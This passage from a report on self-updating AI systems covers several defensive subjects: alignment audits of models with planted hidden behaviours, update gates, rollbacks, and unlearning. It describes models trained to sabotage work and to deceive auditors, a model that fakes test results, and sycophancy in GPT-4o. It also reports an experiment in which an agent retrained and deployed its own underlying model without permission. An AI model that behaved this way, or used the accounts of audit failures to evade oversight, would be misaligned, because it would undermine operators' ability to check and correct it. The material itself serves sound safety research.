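| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by the agent itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone and more than 50% with either of the two best scaffolded tools. They have since fixed a mistake in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The table gives the corrected figures.

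Success rates varied widely between groups of models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups that had learned from documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the other models. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate over all configurations was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

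White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The five tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on this group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and they lowered success by three to four points on models with the stronger training. The researchers had adjusted their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker training, which may explain part of this pattern.

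Yet a white-box tool could be decisive for a particular behaviour. On one model with the bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one audit out of 16 with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with the sparse autoencoder, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific policies, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, so finding this error did not require access to the model's internals. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised people from Anthropic. Scaffolded user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

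These differences also limit what an operator gains by repeating an audit. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five audits would find the behaviour 89% of the time. But if the agent finds a behaviour once in 16 attempts, five audits would find it only about 28% of the time. Five audits would also give the operator fifty guesses to check, and most would be wrong.

### Why useful evidence often did not help

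The scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion were the best tools in the study, but when the agent had to operate these tools itself, they were no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces evidence of the hidden behaviour but the agent still fails to identify the behaviour. They tested the tools separately from the agent to see what evidence each produced, then read the audits to find out what went wrong.

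The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, it tended to supply words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. The scaffolded versions helped because they produced many varied prompts without depending on the agent's persistence.

Misleading results also drew the agent away from methods that worked. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which the agent then pursued. After reading Petri's reports, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. Petri's scenarios mostly concern sabotage, and in half of these audits the agent tested ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. With the reports, the agent's successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 on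 a model that gives in to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 on a model that withholds information to protect animals.

An auditor can have relevant evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that returned the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. It never gave the model an impossible task to see whether the model would fake the result. Recognizing that a clue fits a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer, so a tool can look excellent to researchers who know the fault but give little help to an auditor who does not.

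Evidence can also get lost when an audit produces a lot of it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. Petri held about 2,100 test conversations. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on single conversations, but in its overall report it did so for only one of the three saboteurs, possibly because the models' many other kinds of erratic misbehaviour obscured the evidence. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The test was fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Still, the result suggests that operators should read the most suspicious cases and not rely on an average score or an automatic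 summary.

### Whether auditors need the internals

AuditBench's best tools needed no access to the internals, while the 2025 game seems to favour deeper access. Differences in what each test made available explain much of this apparent conflict, and of the similar conflict with the theorem on undetectable backdoors and the case for white-box audits. The decisive evidence in the game was training data, which AuditBench's agent did not have in any configuration, so AuditBench did not test the kind of access that had mattered most.

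The results also depend on how the team planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents tends to write similar documents when asked to continue plain text, so text completion probably worked on these models as an indirect way to read the training data. Its success rate was far lower on models trained on demonstrations, where it had little to recover. Such tools also require more control than many operators have. A company that can only send chat messages to a rented model cannot choose the first words of the answer or remove the chat format.

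Varied prompts can reveal a behaviour only if at least one of them triggers it. Many of AuditBench's behaviours appear whenever a user raises the right subject. The theorem concerns the opposite extreme, a trigger that nobody without the secret key can guess. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a case in between, a model with a planted loyalty to one party. Automated black-box audits could not reliably distinguish it from an ordinary model. Telling the auditor whom the model was loyal to raised detection only modestly.

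Tools that use the weights have also improved since AuditBench appeared. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in several hundred versions of one model, then trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. The adapter also works on new versions with behaviours that were absent from its training. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The lead may be smaller than it looks, because scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0% in AuditBench's corrected results.

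The replica of the 2025 model named 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. It never named the objective behind them. Reports made with the adapter can also be false. When Shenoy and colleagues looked for models that deliberately do badly on tests, 15.8% of the reports from AuditBench models without this fault described something like it. *WaXup* (2026) found that such an adapter quickly memorizes the models it trains on, and that also training it on blends of several models makes it better at describing AuditBench's behaviours.

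For an operator with neither the training data nor a specific suspicion, these results favour starting with many varied prompts and using white-box tools to find further questions. They do not show that either approach is reliable against a system that tries to deceive its auditors. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, both black-box and white-box methods produced confident wrong answers under stress tests.

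### Planted faults and natural ones

All these scores come from faults that researchers installed on purpose. Most self-updating systems will pick up errors by accident, and no one knows how well success at finding installed faults predicts success at finding accidental ones. Anthropic has pointed out that the data behind a real fault may be extremely rare, or that the fault may not come from any specific data.

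In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to plant a habit in a model affects how easily tools can find it. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then applied four white-box tools. The results varied widely between training methods, and a method that made one habit easy to find could make another hard to find. When the team mixed examples of the habit into the model's original training, as might happen with a natural fault, the habit was usually among the hardest to find. Habits learned by imitating another model's answers were also hard to find. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of tests on these imitating models, compared with 41.1%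 for models trained directly.

Minder and colleagues had found that adding general text to the training data makes a planted change harder to read, but Szablewski and colleagues did not consistently find this. When they mixed equal amounts of general text and the data that planted the change, the activation oracle did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, an operator has little reason to trust a tool that researchers have tested on only one kind of planted fault.

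Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models with planted decision rules and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. When they retrained these models by a gentler method, most of the loss disappeared, and the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. They saw a similar link in models with planted medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. Testing a tool on a damaged model can therefore understate how well the tool works on an undamaged one, although using a narrow, artificial fault can have the opposite effect.

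An ordinary learned error may be easier to find than AuditBench's hardest behaviours because nobody has trained the model to conceal it. Nobody trained the pneumonia models to deny the asthma rule, and a doctor could expose it by changing one input. But no document in the hospital records described the rule, so the method that won the 2025 game would have found nothing.

AuditBench accidentally produced a natural error. An automated check of 11,060 audit records for behaviour that nobody had planted found that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. In the worst case, 66.3% of a model's responses to a set of test prompts contained invented replies, and retraining on corrected data reduced this to 0.6%.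 Much as with Claude's unexpected answers in Russian, researchers noticed the error in the outputs and found its cause in the training data. Both errors were easy to notice, and neither case shows how many less obvious ones the researchers missed.

### False alarms and changing systems

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often auditors miss a fault but not how often they wrongly flag a sound system. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute that included harmless models. The auditors misjudged most of the five models, and at first they suspected all three harmless ones, partly because the opposing team had given these distracting behaviours. The researchers had trained the faulty models to escape detection, so accidental faults might be easier to recognize.

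False alarms matter to an operator who audits every update. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a serious hidden error, and an audit catches 58% of these but also flags 10% of sound updates. Out of 1,000 updates, ten are faulty, and the audit catches about six of them. It also flags 99 sound updates, so only about one alarm in 18 is real. No published test gives the false alarm rate for audits of a real self-updating system.

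Audits also become outdated when a system retrains, so a team that spends weeks on one version will always report on an old one. AI agents can repeat an audit after each update, though the costs add up. An introspection adapter suits this situation better than most tools because, once it is trained, auditors can use it on many versions that come from the same starting model. But it is less sensitive to errors that the starting model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that the adapter brought out in 22% and 26% of answers when a later update had introduced them, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the starting model during the adapter's training.

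In both the 2025 game and AuditBench, the planted faults were in a model's weights. An agent's errors can also come from its memory or tools, so auditors need to test the model with its current memory and tools. If they tested the refund agent with an empty memory, they would find no unrequested refunds.

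## Deciding which updates take effect, and undoing them

An operator whose system updates every night cannot wait for a full audit each time. The operator needs a routine for deciding which updates take effect and a way to undo any bad ones that get through.

### The path of a controlled update

The operator first freezes a candidate by saving a copy of the new version that nobody may change during testing, then tests it on held-out cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) points out that if engineers adjust the candidate after seeing the results, they need new test cases, because the old ones have helped to shape it. Under Lonkar's proposal, a candidate must clearly improve on the current version in at least one respect chosen beforehand. It may lose only a little on each protected ability, measured against a fixed reference version.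 It must also obey rules such as limits on which tools an agent may use, and no score can make up for breaking one. Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

The next step is *shadow mode*, in which the old version keeps doing the work while the operator records the candidate's outputs on the same inputs, as in a hospital's silent trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this step before any live trial of a safety-critical system. Shadow mode gives an incomplete picture of an agent that works in several steps, because the surroundings respond to the old version's actions rather than the candidate's.

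The operator then releases the candidate to a small share of users in a *canary release*, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and an update makes it fail on one in a thousand. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would cause about ten. The canary reveals the error only if someone notices at least one of those ten failures. A lender that waits a year for repayment results, for example, will learn little from a one-week canary.

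If the results are good, the operator extends the release in steps. If not, the operator returns to an earlier saved version, which is called a *rollback*.

There is little evidence on when these safeguards are worth the delay. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that sent every retrained model through a two-stage canary, using 13 data streams. When retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the option of rollback, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because a canary delays good models as well as bad ones. When retraining cost more, the full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, within a limited range of costs. The study counted every wrong prediction equally, so it provides little evidence about systems where a rare failure can do serious harm.

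### What a rollback restores

Saved weights may be enough to undo an update to a model that only sorts images, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, memory, tools and the code that connects them. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds the indexes a model searches and the programs that prepare the data, and recommends saving and restoring all of these together. If the operator of the refund agent restored last month's weights but kept the current memory, the agent would probably keep offering refunds. Restoring last month's memory would remove the entries that led to the refunds, but also every change of address customers had reported since. The operator therefore needs to know when each entry arrived and which update added it.

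The operator must also keep the training data and know which batch went into which update, because restoring f(t) and then retraining on the same faulty D(t) reproduces the error. Sadeghian and colleagues designed their system for cases where a broken data feed looks like a change in the world. After a rollback for this reason, the system blocks retraining until the data look normal or a time limit expires. On the stream they chose to test this, the system rolled back but still did worse than policies that kept retraining.

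A rollback cannot reverse what the faulty version has already done outside the system, such as refusing loans or sending emails. To correct these actions, the operator needs a record of which version took each one. The faulty version's effects also remain in the data. If a hospital model's false alarms caused deaths, those deaths stay in the records, where the next update can learn from them, so the operator has to correct the records from that period or exclude them from the update.

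### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in several of these ways and still had to withdraw it within days. The update made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and doubts, and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

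Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

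The A/B test was a poor check for this error because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to earn. A model that has learned to please raters will probably do well in a trial that counts ratings, and a larger trial would only have measured the same thing more precisely.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Restoring the old model did not undo any bad advice users had already received.

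OpenAI then changed its procedure so that problems such as deception or unreliability can block a release, even if the measurements look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. The company also decided to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Letting testers' judgement block a release may matter most, because it can catch errors for which nobody has written a test. But these are the company's own plans, and neither account shows how well they work.

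### How small risks add up

GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, while a system that retrains every night has 365. If each update independently has a 1% chance of bringing in an undetected error, the chance of at least one after n updates is

1 − 0.99^n

which is about 10% after ten updates, 63% after 100 and 97% after a year. To keep the total at 5% over 100 updates, the operator would have to reduce the risk of each one to about 0.05%.

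Performance can also decline through updates that each seem acceptable. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. They simulated updates to a diagnostic program with a tolerance of five percentage points. One update would lower the share of sick people the program detected by 2.5 points and raise the share of healthy people it cleared by 1.25. The next would do the reverse, so each pair of updates lowered both shares by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each candidate only with the last approved version let both fall well below their starting levels.

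Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, turn comparison with a fixed reference version into a rule with a guarantee. The operator accepts a candidate only if its average score rises by a set margin and, for every category c of task,

new score(c) ≥ starting score(c) − η

where η is the tolerated loss. If every measured score is within ε of the true one, no category can ever fall more than η + 2ε below its start, however many updates the operator accepts. With η at five points and ε at two, the limit is nine points. If the rule uses the previous version's scores instead, k updates can cost a category up to kη, even with perfect measurement.

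Hamm and Zhang tested this with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that repeatedly rewrote a prompt for six kinds of maths task. In 13 of 30 runs under two rules that checked only the average score, at least one category fell by more than 20 points at some stage. In one run, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired the damage in every run, so a test of the final prompt would have missed all 13 losses, but users of a live system would have experienced them. In 30 runs that compared each category with its starting score or its best score so far, no category fell by more than 20 points.

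This protection slows improvement. The average rose by 37 points when the rule used starting scores, compared with 44 when the operator kept any edit that scored higher. The runs were too short to show losses building up when each version is compared only with the one before. In longer simulations where improving one skill often harmed another, comparing with the previous version let a category fall by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs, while comparing with starting scores did so in under 1%. No version of the rule protects unmeasured categories.

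### When one test set serves many updates

Cases with reliable answers are expensive, so operators are tempted to test every update on the same ones. Some updates will do well on those cases by luck, and repeated selection favours them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme example in which the initial model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes, using the test results to search for ones that scored well on the same 100 cases. With an ordinary test that had a 10% error rate, the developer got at least one worse model approved in 75% of simulations. The test results suggested that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

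One remedy is to tell the developer, or the system that proposes its own updates, only whether each update passed. Feng and colleagues combined this with stricter tests designed for it, and kept the chance of any bad approval at 10%. A hidden test set can then be reused for many updates. Suppose a system proposes 100 updates, the operator accepts at most five, and there are six categories of task. By Hamm and Zhang's formula, one hidden set of about 3,100 cases per category guarantees the same precision as 100 fresh sets of 1,000 each. The guarantee no longer holds if the system can read the cases or their scores.

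### Spreading an error budget over updates

An operator can also decide in advance how much risk of a bad update it will accept over the system's whole life, and give each update a part of this *error budget*. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe several ways to divide it. In one of them, the test of the k-th candidate may wrongly pass a candidate that brings no improvement with a probability of at most

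α(k) = δ / (k(k + 1))

where δ is the total budget. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many candidates there are. With δ at 5%, the first candidate gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of ever accepting a candidate that brings no improvement is then at most 5%, provided that each test is valid for the cases the system will meet.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that kept adjusting how finely it calculated integrals. When the program kept any change that did better on eight trial cases, it accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, it accepted no harmful changes and its final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately with a 5% error rate also prevented every harmful change, and used fewer evaluations than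 the error budget.

In other simulations, separate tests led to a wrong acceptance in 3% or 4% of runs, and the budget reduced this to about 0.2%. Nearly all of the reduction came from runs in which the wrongly accepted updates had no effect, rather than a harmful one. The system also ended up performing worse with the budget. In one setting, it accepted about 5.0 useful updates per run, compared with 5.4 with separate tests. The budget provides a guarantee for the whole series of updates, but these results give little reason to expect it to improve performance.

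As the shares shrink, good updates are less likely to pass. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a real improvement had a 29% chance of passing when tested at a 5% error rate, but less than a 5% chance when tested at the tenth candidate's share. In their 2019 paper, Feng and colleagues return each share to the budget after a set period. This limits errors within any period of that length, but not over the system's whole life. In the 2022 paper's method, an approved update's share goes to later updates.

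*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the proportion of accepted updates that are bad instead of trying to prevent every one. The paper tests TRUST on agents that revised their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds. When the agents accepted every update with a higher score, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates brought no real improvement, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' stricter approach accepted only three updates in all the runs combined.

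The average final gain was about 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 when the agents accepted every update that scored higher, so accepting many useless updates lowered the final gain only slightly. TRUST's formal guarantee was much weaker than its results. With the settings used, it ensured only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates would lower the true score by ten points or more.

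These guarantees may not hold when the data changes over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for controlling repeated errors require the data to come from the same population throughout. Self-updating systems are often built because the population changes. An update can also change the data. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines an error budget with a correction for this effect, but does not prove that the combination is safe.

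### Gates that require a proof

The name "Statistical Gödel Machines" refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own program only after finding a formal proof that the change was useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for complex learning systems, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a gate without proofs has a basic limitation. Suppose a classifier labels each proposed change safe or unsafe, and some safe and unsafe changes look alike to it. Scrivens uses the inequality

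share of safe changes accepted ≤ C × (share of unsafe changes accepted)^β

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. To keep the total risk finite over an endless series of changes, the gate must become stricter and stricter. If it does so at certain standard rates, the inequality implies that the expected number of safe changes it accepts is finite too, so improvement eventually stops. Some slower rates escape this result, but the gate still accepts few changes. In one of Scrivens's examples, it could accept at most about 87 of a million safe changes, while a gate based on proofs could accept about half.

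An endless series of updates is a demanding standard, and an operator can gather more evidence for later updates. Wu and colleagues derive a similar limit for tests like their own, but note that it may not apply if the amount of evidence grows.

Scrivens's alternative is to prove that a change is too small to break a safety requirement. If the system is a distance m from breaking it, and changing the weights by one unit can reduce that distance by at most L, then any change smaller than

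r = m / L

is safe. With m = 0.2 and L = 4, the system may change its weights by up to 0.05. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this gate accepted 35% of safe changes. The assurance that it accepts no unsafe ones depends on an estimate of L, because Scrivens could calculate a strict bound only for smaller systems.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper, reports that all 18 classifier gates it tested failed. It also says that the safety check for language models used only ten prompts and does not establish that a model is safe for real use. A proof covers only requirements that someone can state mathematically, which nobody has done for excessive flattery.

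### Who may approve an update

A gate is useless if the system can bypass it, so Wu and colleagues require that the system be unable to alter the program that tests it, the test data, or the record of the remaining error budget. Experiments published in September 2026 by Irregular, an AI security company, give a practical reason for this requirement.

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a language model that powered both a coding agent and an application the agent maintained. The application translated English into an invented query language and at first got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model. It traced the fault to the shared model, retrained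 that model and deployed the new version, although its instructions didn't mention training or replacing a model. Every later copy of the agent would also run on the new model.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the tools and weights for it, and less likely when the application offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiments show that this can happen in a setup that allows it, but they don't measure how often it happens in companies.

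The agent was technically able to train a model and put it into service, and both are normal engineering tasks. But nobody had decided that a request to fix an application included permission to replace the model behind it. Irregular concludes that operators need to control both whether an agent may change a model and how they evaluate and approve the result. In practice, an agent that may train a candidate model should not also have permission to release it. Approval should come from a person or a separate program that the agent cannot alter. A second agent running on the same model would be a poor choice, because replacing the model would change the reviewer too.

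## Removing a learned error and checking that it is gone

A rollback can undo an error only if the operator has an earlier version without it. The pneumonia models had the asthma rule from the start, so someone had to repair them. A hospital could do this by adding code that changes the network's prediction to "high risk" for every patient with recorded asthma. This *masks* the rule's output, but the network still computes a low risk for these patients. If another program used that score to plan a ward's nurse staffing, the error would affect the plan. The code would also miss a patient with unrecorded asthma whose wheezing had the same effect on the network.

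To *remove* the rule, the hospital has to change the network so that asthma no longer lowers the risk it computes. Masking the rule is faster and easier to check, so it is a sensible first step in an emergency, but the operator then has to keep the mask working through every later update.

Removing a wrong rule does not supply the right one. Setting the asthma weight in the logistic regression to zero makes the model treat asthmatics like everyone else, although doctors consider them at greater risk. In *Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (2022), an image classifier had learned from mislabelled images of sevens. Even when the researchers identified all of these images and erased their influence, the classifier's answers to similar images were unpredictable, and the classifier also needed the correct labels.

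### Retraining on corrected data

Retraining from the start on corrected data is the most direct way to remove a learned rule, because the new weights never learn from the bad examples. This worked on the AuditBench models that invented users' replies, after researchers traced the fault to the examples that caused it. But an operator may find only some of the bad examples.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In one experiment, they added a small white patch to some training images and gave them all the same wrong label, so that the classifier learned to give that label whenever the patch appeared. In another, they swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. When they altered 1% of the training set, finding and leaving out 80% of the altered images did not undo the effects. In a set of 50,000 images,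 that would leave 100 altered images.

Weakening the weights most important to the known bad examples removed the patch's effect when the researchers had identified only 10% of the altered images, but it lowered overall accuracy and failed completely on the swapped labels. An operator who finds some bad records should therefore use them to search for similar ones before retraining.

The asthma rule is harder to repair in this way because the records were accurate. The hospital could leave out the asthmatic patients, but no corrected record could show how they would have fared at home.

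### Editing the weights

Retraining a large language model from the start is too expensive for a single error, so researchers have looked for ways to change one association directly. An early method was ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats the weight matrix W of one layer as a lookup table. For a subject such as Emmanuel Macron, the layer receives a pattern of activations k, the key, and returns another pattern, the value Wk, which helps determine what the model writes about him. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of making a model answer that Macron is the president of England. ROME finds a value v\* that leads to this answer, then adds a small matrix Δ so that

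(W + Δ)k ≈ v\*.

The simplest matrix that does this is

Δ = (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

It also affects other subjects. For a subject with key k′, the layer's output changes by

Δk′ = (v\* − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k).

If the two keys have nothing in common, k · k′ is zero and nothing changes. If k · k′ is a tenth of k · k, the other subject's value moves by a tenth as much as Macron's. ROME reduces this spillover by taking into account which keys the layer usually receives. MEMIT, a later method, makes many edits at once by choosing the Δ that minimizes

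‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts, K₀ and V₀ are those the edit should preserve, and λ sets how much preservation counts.

ROME is intended as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. It also edits facts in only one direction. An edit to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" may not change how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in".

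Self-updating systems need many edits, one after another, and the spillover accumulates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, both failed after about 2,000 single edits. The models lost the new facts and also much of their general language ability. Yet 10,000 edits made jointly still worked. In the worst case, the total change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if each edit protects them. Liu and colleagues devised a way of making single edits that gives the same result as one joint edit, which keeps the total change within a fixed limit. (With edits to several layers that affect one another, the match is only approximate.)

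*MEMOIR* (2025) presents another method for long series of edits. The table shows both papers' results on standard question sets. The papers used different models, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method and question set | Edits | Gives the new answer | Gives it when the question is reworded | Keeps unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% |
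| Liu and colleagues, ZsRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% |
| MEMOIR, ZsRE | 15,000 | 87% | 78% | 98% |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 15,000 | 2% | 2% | 0% |

General tests can miss the damage that editing does. On CounterFact, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000, although by then it gave its original answer to only 8.8% of unrelated questions. *HiEdit* (2026), another recent method, chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples, both early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 edits.

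These tests mostly involve single facts, such as which river a ferry crosses. A rule such as "offer refunds to get better ratings" has no single subject to serve as the key, so good results with facts are weak evidence that editing could remove it. Some methods also put the correction in an added module and leave the original weights unchanged. The old association remains in those weights, so the repair is closer to hiding the error than removing it.

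### Unlearning and relearning

*Unlearning* methods train a model further so that it stops producing particular knowledge or behaviour. One common method minimizes

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

where L_forget is the model's prediction error on the material to remove, L_retain is its error on material to keep, and α balances the two. The minus sign makes training increase the error on the unwanted material.

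Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed this fact only if someone who examined the new weights could do no better than guess the year. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, Y for the correct answer and I for mutual information.

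Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning methods to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. A model that had lost the remaining facts could not recover them from the others. Yet for facts from the model's original training, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, which suggests that the methods had mostly made the facts harder to access instead of removing them.

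In one experiment, facts that a model had learned in a later round of training seemed easier to remove. This is mildly encouraging for operators of self-updating systems, who often want to remove something a recent update introduced. However, the facts were invented birthdays, and the experiment did not test removing a rule of behaviour.

Removed knowledge can return quickly. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning reduced one model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.8% to 38.9%, but 25 training steps on related examples raised it to 61.0%. With a newer method, accuracy was 44.5% after 25 steps but reached 58.4% after 100, so the method mainly delayed the knowledge's return.

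Ordinary training can bring removed knowledge back by accident. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored two unlearned models' performance by training them on unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar sentence structure as a hidden cause, so a filter for the removed subject could miss the examples that cause relearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation from networks trained on logical clauses. Training on unrelated clauses moved the weights largely back along the path they had taken when a clause was erased. A system that retrains every night may therefore undo its own repair, even if the new data contain nothing about the error.

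*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that nearly all the removed knowledge came back after 200 training steps, whichever unlearning method the researchers used. But their own method produces a fixed change to the weights, so an operator who controls the weights can save that change and add it again after each update, which takes little compute.

A more lasting approach is to train a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a new network to imitate the outputs of one that had already undergone unlearning. The new network learned the wanted behaviour but mostly not the unwanted abilities, presumably because it did not inherit the old weights, where the hidden knowledge remained. This can take a lot of computation, so the team also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. That also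 made the removal harder to reverse.

### Steering as a repair

Operators can also repair behaviour by steering a model's activations. A *persona vector* is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait such as flattery. Researchers compute it by having a model give answers that show the trait and answers that do not, then subtracting the average activations of the second set from those of the first. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the system is in use can suppress the trait, but it leaves the weights that produce the trait unchanged. The trait can therefore return if the steering program fails or an update rotates the direction.

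In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using the vector during training instead. At one layer, the activation h becomes

h′ = h + εv

for as long as training lasts, where ε sets the strength. The operator then takes the vector away. Adding the unwanted trait sounds like the opposite of a repair. But training changes the weights to make the model's answers more like the examples, and if the vector already supplies the flattery in the examples, the weights have less need to change in that direction.

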